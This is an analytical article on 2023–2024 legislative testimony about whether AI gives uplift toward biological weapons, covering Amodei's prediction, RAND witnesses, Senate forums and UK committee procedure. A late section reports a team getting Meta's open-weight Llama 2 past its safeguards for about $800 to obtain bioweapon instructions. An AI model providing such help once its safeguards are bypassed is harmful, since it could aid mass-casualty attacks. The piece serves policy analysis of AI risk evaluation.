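# Bioweapons claims in legislative testimony on AI risk, 2023–2024

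## The bioweapons claim and how legislatures take evidence

In 2023 and 2024, witnesses told committees of the US Senate and the UK Parliament that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons, and some predicted when. The best known of these warnings came on 25 July 2023 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make such a weapon, although incompletely and unreliably. He wrote that there was a substantial risk that they would supply all of it in two to three years without appropriate guardrails. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so his forecast can now be compared with evidence. How much the comparison can settle depends on exactly what the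 witnesses claimed and how rigorously anyone tested their claims at the time.

### Uplift and its baseline

Someone who wants to cause harm already has libraries, search engines and published papers, so what matters about AI is what it adds. Researchers call this *uplift*, the improvement that AI gives a person at a harmful task over what that person could do with the internet and other existing sources. If a fraction p₀ of a group completes a task with existing sources, and a fraction p₁ completes it with an AI system as well, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. If, hypothetically, 2 in 100 people succeed without AI and 4 in 100 succeed with it, a witness could truthfully say that the success rate rose by two percentage points or that it doubled, and the two statements would give a committee rather different impressions.

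The baseline, p₀, is easy to leave out. Red teaming, in which people test a system by trying to get harmful results from it, does not provide one. A biologist who gets an accurate and worrying answer from a chatbot has shown that it has the knowledge, but the uplift is close to zero if the same passage is in a textbook. Amodei implied a baseline when he spoke of knowledge that neither Google nor textbooks provide, but he gave no figure for how people fared without AI. Measuring that requires a control group. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described such a trial at a hearing on 19 September 2023, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). RAND was comparing teams that had current AI systems with teams that did not, and he could not yet comment on the results.

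Uplift also varies with the person. Novice uplift, the gain to people without training in biology, may be large where expert uplift, the gain to trained people or well-funded groups, is small, because experts already know most of the answers. But experts are the ones who can act on a new answer. Measured uplift depends on the baseline of existing sources as well, which includes older AI models once they are freely available. A new model that slightly improves on an older one therefore shows little uplift, even if the two together have added a good deal since 2022.

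### What stands in the way of an attack

An attacker needs more than knowledge, and two kinds of AI affect those other needs differently. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind chatbots, is a general AI system trained on text, and a beginner can use one in plain English. A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Using one well generally takes some training in the field.

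| Barrier | What an LLM could do | What a biological design tool could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information: knowledge that people can write down | Most directly affected: an LLM can find, combine and explain scattered material | Could add designs that no publication contains |
| Tacit knowledge: laboratory skill learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing | Perhaps some help, by explaining to a beginner why an attempt failed; how much is in dispute | Little, since its user needs such skill already |
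| Materials: biological material, equipment, supplies | Advice, which does not supply the goods | Little directly, though a new design may fall outside controls written for known agents |
| Production: making enough of an agent in working condition | Advice; the physical work remains | Little directly |
| Delivery: getting the agent to its victims | Advice; the physical work remains | Indirect, through the properties of the agent |
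| Intent: wanting to do it at all | No direct effect, though an easier task might tempt more people | No direct effect |

Some controls address one barrier regardless of the others. Gene synthesis screening, for example, limits access to materials by having makers of custom DNA check what customers order and who they are. It works the same way whether a buyer learned what to order from a chatbot or a journal.

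Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the September hearing that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed roughly 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists, on about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Officials then thought this was the smallest programme that could work. In the 1990s the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo made several failed attempts with a handful of trained staff, although it managed many of the steps. Allen concluded from the contrast that such work had become much cheaper and less complex. Aum Shinrikyo's failure also supports a more cautious reading, because the group had both the intent and the scientists. Allen did not say which barrier stopped it.

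How much an LLM changes the overall danger depends on which barrier was holding people back. If a share *i* of some population has the necessary information, and a share *r* of those people could overcome every other barrier, then the share able to attack is *i* × *r*. If AI raises *i* from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, the number of capable people grows tenfold. If *i* was already 90 per cent, raising it to 100 per cent increases the number by only about a ninth. This calculation holds *r* constant, which could overstate the effect, because people who gain the information late may well be worse at everything else, or understate it, because a good LLM might raise *r* too. Witnesses disagreed about *i*. At the September hearing, Alstott described information as the last barrier to biological weapons, while Dewey Murdick, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,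 considered that barrier already extremely low.

### Four kinds of claim

Amodei makes four claims in his few sentences on biology, and each needs its own evidence. They concern AI systems in 2023, AI systems two to three years later, what would happen without safeguards, and how many people would then be able to attack.

A witness might say, "A chatbot that anyone can use today gets an untrained person further in the laboratory than a search engine does." This claim is about present systems, and an experiment can test it. Researchers can randomly assign novices to work with or without the chatbot and count how many complete each step, ideally in a wet-lab study, where participants do physical laboratory work on something harmless. A clear lead for the chatbot group would confirm the claim, but equal results would refute it only if the study had enough participants to detect a difference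 worth worrying about. Written tests are cheaper and more common, but they don't test tacit knowledge.

The claim that "by 2026 chatbots will supply every piece of knowledge that an attacker lacks" is an extrapolation, so no experiment can refute it on the day of the hearing. Until 2026, the best available evidence comes from giving identical tests to successive models. The results show whether scores are rising and how fast, but someone still has to argue that the tested skill is the one attackers lack. In 2026, researchers can repeat the experiment on the systems then available. Even then, a prediction of "substantial risk" is hard to judge because it gives a probability without a number, and a miss counts heavily against a forecast of 90 per cent but hardly at all against one of 20 per cent.

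A third witness might tell the committee, "Without its safeguards, this model would coach anyone through the work." Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers can confirm or refute the claim by checking whether the model provides uplift with its safeguards off. The developer has that version, but most outsiders do not unless the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its trained parameters and anyone can run and modify it. A refusal from the protected version proves nothing either way, and neither does a year without an attack while the safeguards were on. The same is true for Amodei's prediction, because he made it conditional on missing guardrails.

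The claim that "thousands of people will soon be able to do what a few dozen can do now" is the hardest to test. It requires estimating how many people could mount an attack today, which nobody can count, and how many could do so with AI. Experiments on novices measure only the share who complete a given task. Estimating how many people could carry out a whole attack also requires knowing what share would get past each remaining barrier, and no ethical study can follow its participants to the end. Evidence that ordinary people complete most of the steps on harmless stand-ins would support the claim, while evidence that a single barrier still stops nearly everyone would count strongly against it. Attacks are poor evidence because they are rare and people who have the ability but not the intent leave no trace.

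### What a Senate hearing checks

The Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Witnesses file a written statement at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud, and then take questions, often in turns of five minutes per senator. Senators can send further questions afterwards for witnesses to answer in writing. The committee must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days, and the printed record may also include letters from people who did not testify.

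The advance statement gives senators and their staff time to prepare. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 hearing, had read the witnesses' statements and referred to a two-year timeline for the worst biological dangers before any of them had spoken. The spoken summary can also omit parts of the written statement. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), published four days after the hearing, Amodei repeated the estimate of two to three years but left out the condition about guardrails.

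Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committees that heard Amodei in July and Alstott in September are exceptions and swear in witnesses by custom. An oath deters lying, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, including sincere forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

A second witness who knows the subject is the better test of a factual claim, but whether there is one depends on whom the committee invites. Members of the minority party can call witnesses under what the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls the "minority witness rule". Murdick sat beside Alstott and could dispute his point within minutes. Amodei shared his panel with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both professors of computer science, so no biosecurity specialist was there to question his account of what laboratory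 work requires. He also described his company's research only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators more in private. That is a defensible choice with dangerous material, but it keeps the evidence out of the public record. After a hearing, nobody has a duty to rule on whether a witness was right.

### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI and ran nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who hosted the series, counted more than 150 participating experts. Its later policy roadmap lists them and links to their written statements. The public knows about the discussions themselves largely from what participants chose to repeat. Miller (2023) pieced together attendees' accounts in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

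Biological weapons came up at the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios". The guest list provided some check, since Anthropic and OpenAI staff appeared alongside Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher turned investor. But Schumer opened by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds or less to state a probability of doom, which is a poor way to examine evidence. Critics, including some forum participants, later objected to the closed-door format in reactions collected by Tech Policy Press.

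The forums' privacy also creates a problem when someone repeats a claim outside them. Six days after the first forum, Senator Maggie Hassan told the September hearing that a researcher at the forum had described getting instructions for a biological weapon from one of Meta's AI systems. Her account is in the hearing's official transcript. Every witness at the hearing swore an oath, but the researcher had made his claim elsewhere, and nobody at the hearing could question him about it.

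### Evidence to UK select committees

A UK select committee, a cross-party group of members of one House of Parliament, usually conducts an inquiry over months. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes the stages. The committee first publishes a call for evidence, which anyone may answer. Members draw on the submissions when they choose witnesses and prepare questions, and the committee normally ends by publishing a report that cites the evidence it relied on. The government must respond formally to a Commons committee's report, and should do so within two months.

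This procedure allows more checking than a single afternoon in the Senate. Contributors must clearly reference published material. An older edition, the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016), asks them for facts that members could put to other witnesses, so an informed witness may respond to a claim weeks after it was submitted. Witnesses can also correct the record with a note. However, the committee decides which claims to pursue, and a published submission has not necessarily been verified.

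The penalties for misleading a committee are weaker than they sound. Committees can take evidence on oath but almost never do. Knowingly misleading one is a contempt of the House. But according to the UK Parliament website, Sir Malcolm Jack, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, told MPs that the prospect of contempt no longer frightens people. Parliamentary privilege also protects witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence. This lets them speak freely about powerful companies, but it also means a company cannot sue over a false statement about its product.

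The House of Lords uses a similar process. Its Communications and Digital Committee stopped taking submissions for an inquiry into LLMs on 5 September 2023 and in November questioned Google DeepMind, the German developer Aleph Alpha, the Government Office for Science and the responsible minister, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. The committee then published its report, the government replied, and the chair was still writing to the department in October 2024. The executive had no comparable duty to reply to the Senate hearings or the forums. However, a government reply deals mainly with recommendations, and a minister can accept a recommendation about biological risk without taking a position on the factual claim behind it.

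## Senate testimony from March to July 2023 and the two-to-three-year prediction

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, told senators on 8 March 2023 that AI could help design biological weapons, but he gave no date. Amodei testified more than four months later, in July, and cited Matheny's testimony to the Judiciary subcommittee as a sign that others shared his concern. But the two men were concerned about rather different dangers, and neither provided a study that the public could check.

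### Matheny's warning without a date

On 28 February 2023, Matheny spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about AI and synthetic biology, which is the engineering of living things. In the text that RAND (2023) published, he said new tools in synthetic biology could let a state, a group or an individual build viruses capable of killing many millions of people. He discussed the dangers of AI separately, saying it could produce disinformation on an unprecedented scale and new cyber weapons, and did not link it to the viruses.

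Eight days later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that AI posed grave challenges for which the country was unprepared, and his list now included the design of advanced biological weapons. Much of the text repeated the February version, including the point that little outwardly distinguishes benign from malicious use of the technology. It no longer mentioned synthetic biology, perhaps only because the second hearing was about AI alone. Matheny cited sources for his claims about American leadership in AI, China's national strategy and military uses of AI, but none for the sentence on biological weapons. The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones.

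The official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that one senator, the chairman Gary Peters, took this up. Late in the hearing he asked about AI in the hands of the Chinese government. Matheny replied that AI can speed up other technologies, citing AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He expected great benefits for medicine but worried that states with fewer taboos than democracies would use such tools to develop new pathogens. Peters then asked how concerned the committee should be about AI being applied to toxins or chemical agents. Matheny again named China, which he said had historically invested in biological weapons, and added that AI might help a state enhance pathogens faster and perhaps direct them at particular populations. Peters moved on to another witness and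 the privacy of biometric data.

Nobody asked Matheny what evidence he had or how soon he expected the danger. Republicans were the senators most likely to challenge a Democratic chairman's witness, but Ron Johnson, standing in as the committee's senior Republican, announced at the start that none would attend, because Peters had refused to let one of their witnesses appear by video. In his closing remarks, Peters said that AI developments "can create entirely new types of cyber and biological threats", whereas Matheny had written of "potential applications".

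Matheny was mainly describing expert uplift from biological design tools, with a government as the user. He also urged caution about publishing LLMs that people could misuse, but this was in reply to Blumenthal on another subject, and he did not mention biology. Amodei referred to Matheny, but Amodei was worried about a chatbot that would help non-experts. Matheny also gave no date, so his remarks do not corroborate Amodei's two-to-three-year prediction.

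### The argument in Amodei's written statement

Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and copyright infringement, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for someone to use them to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Long-term risks involved autonomous systems that people might fail to control.

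He asked the subcommittee to concentrate on the middle group of risks. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, he said in his spoken opening that these risks were alarming because they were both imminent and severe. He had given another reason in writing, which was that long-term risks were too abstract for policy to address directly and that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". Work on biological risk was thus partly practice for addressing long-term risks, which helps explain why an AI company devoted so much of a short statement to it.

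Amodei's argument starts with growth rates. He wrote that one can roughly measure the power or intelligence of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each factor but did not multiply the rates together.

| Factor | Growth per year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of chips | 2 to 5 times | 4 to 25 times | 8 to 125 times |
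| Speed of chips (doubling every one to two years) | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 4 times | 2.8 to 8 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| All three multiplied | 5.7 to 20 times | 32 to 400 times | about 180 to 8,000 times |

Even the slowest case is a large increase, but the fastest three-year case is 250 times the slowest two-year case. Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation" therefore covers a very wide range of future systems.

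Before mentioning his company's biology research, he concluded from these rates that Congress should make policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years. He then used the same interval to define medium-term risks, and after that applied it to biological weapons. The figure looks more like a general planning horizon than a result of the biology study, and he never explained to the subcommittee how the study related to it.

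In the biological part of his testimony, Amodei reported that AI systems in 2023 filled in some of the specialised steps "incompletely and unreliably". He forecast that, without appropriate safeguards, later systems might fill in all of them, which could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

That conclusion assumes that a lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers. Amodei allowed for other barriers, calling the shortage of knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". He did not say how much of the safety it accounted for.

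His three policy requests follow more closely from the growth rates than from the biology:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on company servers, and require companies to protect those models against theft.
- New models should have to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with national security risks such as biology first in line. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.
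- Congress should fund research on measurement, since the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, as the body to oversee it.

All three of Amodei's proposals are controls on AI. He did not ask for gene synthesis screening or, as Matheny had, for better defences against disease, although either would help against an attacker who learned what he needed elsewhere. The omission is a gap in his programme because he expected some people to get around controls on AI by stealing a model, building their own or adapting an open one.

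### What Anthropic disclosed about its study

The evidence for the prediction came from a single research project. Amodei told the subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with "world-class biosecurity experts" to study whether current AI systems could fill in some of the more difficult steps in bioweapons production. He said Anthropic had briefed US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". In response, he said, the company had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests, built systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules, and begun a trial scheme for sharing its findings with other AI companies.

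According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal recalled a conversation in which Amodei had mentioned another company that used graduate students for the same kind of testing, and asked whether the law should require testers to have real expertise. Amodei agreed that the level of expertise should be very high. He called the episode an object lesson, because a company can believe in good faith that its test is reliable and later find that it was not. In biology, he said, the key had been to bring in world experts and "zero in on a few things".

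Amodei did not tell senators how many experts took part, which models they tested, how they graded the answers or how often the models failed. He also described no comparison group, an omission made more serious by the reliance on experts. Specialists know what to ask and can recognise a correct answer among several wrong ones, so a good expert red team shows roughly the most that a model can provide. Amodei's conclusion was about people without that expertise, who may get much less from the same model and may be unable to tell which part of an unreliable answer to discard. Expert testing is the right way to avoid false reassurance, since graduate students could well miss something dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much a model increases what novices can do.

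There are sound reasons for keeping much of this private. From a list of the steps where chatbots gave good help and the steps where they failed, an attacker could learn when to use one and when to look elsewhere. Other companies' models might have had the same weakness in July 2023 without the same protections, so Amodei wanted to share the findings with those companies first. Security researchers commonly do the same with software flaws, informing the maker before the public. Amodei also offered senators a private briefing, so the people who had to decide were not excluded.

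Biologists outside the briefings could not check whether the supposedly unpublished knowledge had in fact been published, or whether the graders had been too generous. The officials' unease is weak evidence on either question, because they were reacting to Anthropic's account of its own work, and Amodei was the one who reported their reaction. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. A warning that a product may soon be dangerous advertises its power, and costly testing rules are easier for a well-funded company to bear. But Amodei was also inviting regulation that he admitted could slow his own business.

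Anthropic could have given senators the number of experts, the grading rules, an overall failure rate and the result for people using only the internet, all without naming any biological task. When Alstott described RAND's trial to another committee that September, he was able to explain in public which groups it compared. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) reported that his consultancy had been working with AI companies on the problem since February 2023, and that this work included controlled experiments as well as red teaming. The expertise for a comparison was therefore available while Anthropic ran its study.

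In his written statement, Amodei claimed more for Anthropic's safeguards than the details he gave support. He wrote that the company had introduced measures "to ensure" that nobody misused its current system in this way, but then described training that made harmful answers "less likely". He was franker in the introduction, where he called the company's safety measures in general "far from perfect", a phrase he repeated in his spoken testimony.

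### From computing power to missing steps

The growth rates are forecasts of the inputs to an AI system. A conclusion about biology also requires knowing how success at the missing steps changes as those inputs grow, and Amodei gave the subcommittee no measurements of this.

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let *C* stand for the combined total of chips, speed and algorithmic efficiency, and let *pⱼ*(*C*) be the chance that a model trained with *C* gives usable help on step *j*. The growth rates predict *C*. The claim about "all the missing pieces" concerns every *pⱼ* at once. If there are *n* missing steps and failures on them are independent, the chance of usable help throughout is the product

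*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*.

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent reliability per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real failures tend to cluster and a user can ask again or consult someone else. Even so, a model that fills "some" steps unreliably may be very far from filling all of them, yet a final improvement from good to very good answers can turn a mostly useless assistant into a mostly successful one. Someone who looked only at whole attempts would get little warning of that change.

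Amodei expected the improvement partly because of AI's past progress. He wrote that he had been among the first researchers to document the smooth, rapid progress of AI, in 2018 at OpenAI, and had seen the trend hold many times since. Two years before his testimony, people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, but chatbots now did so often. The study also gave him a more specific argument. If models could already fill in steps that no textbook explains, they evidently did not always need a written answer, and a larger model might infer more of what specialists had left unsaid.

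Past progress is a better predictor of general progress than of progress on a particular task. Performance averaged over many tasks can rise smoothly while one skill stalls and another jumps. The steps that models could not supply in 2023 were also probably the harder ones, so success on the easier ones is weak evidence of how much more computing the rest require. More computing may help a model combine scattered clues that specialists have published, but a larger model trained on the same text has much less to work with when the task depends on hands-on skill that nobody has recorded. Progress with humour is a poor guide to progress on such tasks, because the internet is full of jokes and almost anyone can judge one.

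Anthropic could have tested the relationship. It had launched Claude 2 that month, and experts could have put the same questions to both generations of the model and graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Two data points would not have established a reliable trend, but they would have shown whether the model was improving at the hard steps as well as in its other abilities. Amodei presented no such comparison at the hearing. On the public evidence of July 2023, his forecast was an informed judgement by someone with an unusually good view of AI progress. A reasonable listener could have accepted the growth rates and still expected the biological danger to arrive in one year or in ten.

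### One prediction in several wordings

The prediction changed during the afternoon, first in Blumenthal's opening remarks. Amodei had written two to three years, but Blumenthal gave a timeline of two years, which he attributed to "a number of" the witnesses, and thought it might be shorter.

In his spoken opening, Amodei left out the condition about safeguards and changed the outcome. He had written that better AI could widen the range of people with the capability to attack, but he told the senators it would be "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He later told Blumenthal that the biological risks "are likely to come in two to three years". When Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do first, Amodei said that to focus minds on biology he would "really target" 2025 and 2026, with perhaps some chance of 2024.

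News reports led with different versions of the warning. Fox News opened by saying that AI could be "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks. The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of biological weapons. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) led with the claim that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, and even to helping produce weapons of mass destruction.

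| Version | Strength | Timing | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in writing | Substantial risk | Two to three years | No appropriate safeguards | AI able to fill in every missing piece; more people could have the capability |
| Amodei, spoken opening | Substantial risk | Two to three years | None | The same ability, enabling many more actors to attack |
| Amodei, answering Blumenthal | Likely | Two to three years | None | "Bio risks" from models |
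| Amodei, answering Hawley | No probability | 2025 or 2026, some chance of 2024 | Nothing in place to restrain AI systems | "A really bad time" |
| Blumenthal, opening the hearing | Treated as expected | Two years, perhaps less | None | The most severe biological dangers |
| Fox News, first sentence | Could | A few years | None | Bad actors around the world able to attack |
| The Washington Times, first sentence | Will | Not-too-distant future | None | Biological weapons spread to irresponsible actors |

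The differences affect how to judge the prediction afterwards. "Likely" ordinarily means more than an even chance, whereas people call a one-in-ten risk substantial when the harm is great enough. Amodei may have meant that a substantial risk was likely to exist by then, which is weaker than saying that the harm was likely. This charitable reading would reconcile the two terms, but his spoken sentence is too ambiguous to confirm it.

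The dates also differ, since two to three years from the hearing ended in July 2026, but an answer of "2026" runs to the end of December. Amodei may also have intended those years as a deadline for lawmakers, since he gave them in reply to a question about what Congress should do. In another exchange, he told Hawley that new chip plants in the United States would take something like five or seven years, while some of the "very scary applications" were two to three years off.

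The missing condition makes the largest difference, because without it a listener would expect the danger to arrive whatever companies did. Amodei's answer on open models, in Hendrix's transcript, suggests why he might have thought the condition hard to meet. He said that a developer that keeps control of a model can change it or cut off a user, but that once the model has been released "there's no ability to do that". He considered the risks of the open models published by July 2023 relatively limited but worried about later, larger ones. He never specified whose safeguards would count, so it is unclear whether one unprotected model would be enough to meet his condition.

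The written version is the fairest to hold him to, because he had time to compose it, it was the fullest, and he submitted it for the record. But the people at the hearing heard his spoken remarks.

### Bengio and Russell on biology and timing

Amodei's fellow witnesses shared his alarm about AI but added no evidence for his two-to-three-year prediction. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) lists biological weapons as one example of deliberate misuse, alongside computer viruses and disinformation. Bengio wrote that an AI system trained on molecular biology data can help design medicines, but that someone could also ask it to design a weapon. He thought such misuse was "already a possibility with present systems" and that AI would make it possible for many more people without expertise.

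That claim is in one respect bolder than Amodei's, because it concerns the present. Bengio also cited a paper on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which non-experts got advice about dangerous pathogens from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The exercise is evidence that a chatbot would answer such questions, but showing uplift would also require evidence that the students did better than they would have with a search engine.

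Bengio gave a timetable only for AI in general. He expected systems that match people at most mental tasks within "a few years to a couple of decades", and worried most about the case of five years or less, because governments would need longer than that to prepare. Directly after Amodei told the hearing that biological risks were two to three years away, Bengio said he completely agreed about the timeline. But he then stressed the uncertainty and repeated his own range, and the rest of his answer dealt mainly with rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. His agreement is therefore weak support for Amodei's date. His most practical remark on biology was that specialists in biological and chemical weapons should work with AI researchers on countermeasures, in non-profit organisations.

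Russell mentioned biological weapons once in his opening, when he said the authorities should be able to force a company to withdraw an AI system that breaks certain prohibitions, "from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons". He gave no date for that danger and no evidence about it. His main subject was how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and he told senators that LLMs were only part of what general AI would need.

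### Where the senators' questions went

TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported the next day that senators of both parties had expressed alarm, with a focus on biological attack. The transcript, however, shows that four senators asked questions and that none of their first-round questions was about biology.

Blumenthal, a Democrat, began with threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. Hawley thought control of AI by a few companies and governments was a huge problem. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about faked election videos, phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, and researchers' access to data from social media companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked about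 privacy and musicians' livelihoods. In the second round, Hawley turned to national security and asked about chips and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He then asked about poorly paid contractors in Kenya who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI.

That left Blumenthal as the only senator to ask about biology, and his first question on it merged two dangers. He described "superhuman" AI, perhaps a couple of years away, that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, whereas Amodei had warned about a person getting missing knowledge from a chatbot. Amodei replied that the biological risks were two to three years away and that truly autonomous systems would come later, though possibly not much later. Blumenthal's other question on biology, the one about the testers' qualifications, concerned how the law should treat such studies in future. He already knew something of Anthropic's methods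 from an earlier conversation with Amodei. No senator asked during the hearing how the experts had reached their finding, or why Amodei expected the remaining steps to take two to three years.

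## The September 2023 forum and hearing, where the claim was disputed

The bioweapons claim came up again on 13 September 2023, seven weeks after Amodei testified, at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a closed-door meeting attended by most of the Senate. The campaigner Tristan Harris said that Llama 2, Meta's new open-weight LLM, had given his team instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that such information was already online. Six days later, Hassan repeated Harris's account, but not Zuckerberg's reply, at a public hearing where two witnesses disagreed on much the same point.

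### Who reported the exchange

Harris runs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harms from social media and AI. The center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, which introduces a podcast episode about the day, confirms that he and his co-founder Aza Raskin criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

The details come from press reports. The Washington Post reported that Harris had obtained directions for a biological weapon but did not identify the weapon. Business Insider identified it as anthrax, citing one person familiar with the forum and two senators who attended. According to the same two senators, Zuckerberg replied that anyone looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Business Insider reported that Harris answered that no such guides come up there, and that they would not match Llama 2's level of detail and guidance if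 they did. The figures of $800 and a few hours' work are on the official record because Hassan repeated them at her hearing. She attributed them only to "an AI researcher," but her account plainly matches Harris's.

The format left little room to pursue any of this. Each speaker had three minutes, according to an attendee who spoke to Fortune (2023) anonymously because of the forum's rules. The attendee recalled Zuckerberg raising the question of closed versus open-source models. Meta published his opening speech as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, in which Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. The published text is the speech as prepared for delivery, so it does not record his reply to Harris. One senator told Business Insider that their exchange was one of the few moments that caught people's attention, and that the forum then moved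 straight on to the next speaker.

Meta declined to comment on the exchange, and Harris did not respond to Business Insider. His team did not publish what the model had written. Withholding the instructions was sensible if they were workable, but it meant that outside specialists could not assess them.

### What each man's point proves about uplift

Harris's result is mainly evidence about safeguards. If his account is accurate, a small team could cheaply get an open-weight model to answer a request it was supposed to refuse, and Meta could do nothing about copies already downloaded. According to the senators, Zuckerberg did not deny this. Two people familiar with Meta said they would expect the same of any LLM above a certain size unless its developer had deliberately restricted it. The $800 was the cost of getting the model to answer, though a senator who was not listening closely could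 have mistaken it for the cost of a weapon.

To show uplift, Harris would also have needed evidence that the instructions were correct, that an untrained person could follow them, and that the same person would have done worse with a search engine. His remark about YouTube addressed only the comparison with other sources, and the press accounts mention no systematic test behind it.

There was some reason to doubt that the instructions were complete. Amodei had testified in July that AI systems could fill in the hard-to-find steps only incompletely and unreliably, and Llama 2, which was weaker than that year's leading closed models, is unlikely to have done better. If its answer was right, the model had most likely learned it from public web pages, which make up much of the training text. That would support Zuckerberg's point about the baseline.

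Zuckerberg's reply, as reported, does not settle whether Llama 2 provided uplift. If a correct and usable guide was easy to find online, then *p₀*, the success rate with existing sources, was already about as high as written instructions could make it, and Llama 2 added little. But a beginner may not be able to find such a guide or tell it from incorrect ones, and a video cannot answer questions about what the viewer has misunderstood. An LLM that did the searching and sorting for a beginner would provide uplift even if everything in its answer was already public. It could also lower the success rate by mixing errors that a novice could not spot into fluent text.

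The two men could have resolved part of their argument without publishing anything dangerous. Biosecurity specialists could have confidentially compared Llama 2's answer with the best material a layperson found online in the same few hours, and told senators only which was more accurate. Nobody at the forum examined the matter at length, according to Business Insider's sources.

### Hassan's version of the story

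The hearing on 19 September lasted just under an hour and a half and also covered drones, deepfakes, fentanyl and quantum computing. Hassan said in her opening that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic AI risks, such as AI helping terrorists who seek unconventional weapons, than to other risks. She questioned Alstott first. She told him about the $800, called the episode a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), and asked whether bad actors might use AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons.

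Hassan's account, as recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, omits Zuckerberg's reply and gives Harris a credential he lacked. He had studied persuasive technology and become known as a critic of social media. A few minutes later, Hassan began a question to Murdick with "As we heard earlier" and said that jailbreaks create enormous potential for dangerous outcomes. The only account of a jailbreak given at the hearing was her own summary of a private remark. Alstott had agreed that there was a risk but had not vouched for Harris's result.

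### Alstott's claim about existing models

Alstott had submitted a much stronger claim in writing. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) stated that existing AI models could already help non-state actors conceive, design and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected that, without safeguards, further progress would lower the barriers until one person acting alone could cause a pandemic that killed millions, but he gave no date for this. Amodei had placed the substantial risk two to three years ahead, so Alstott made the bolder claim about the AI of 2023.

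He cited no study for the claim. The only other work in his notes is earlier testimony by Matheny, the head of his own organisation, RAND. RAND reminds readers that testimony is not a research publication, although its witnesses routinely draw on research. Alstott did have relevant experience from managing work on biosecurity, among other subjects, at the research agency of the US intelligence community, and from dealing with technology risks at the White House. He may well have known things he could not share. Later in the hearing, he told Hassan that non-state actors had tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale and never succeeded, but that there had been "fairly recent close-ish calls within the classified record". Such cases would be evidence that some groups have the intent, but he did not suggest that AI had played any part in them.

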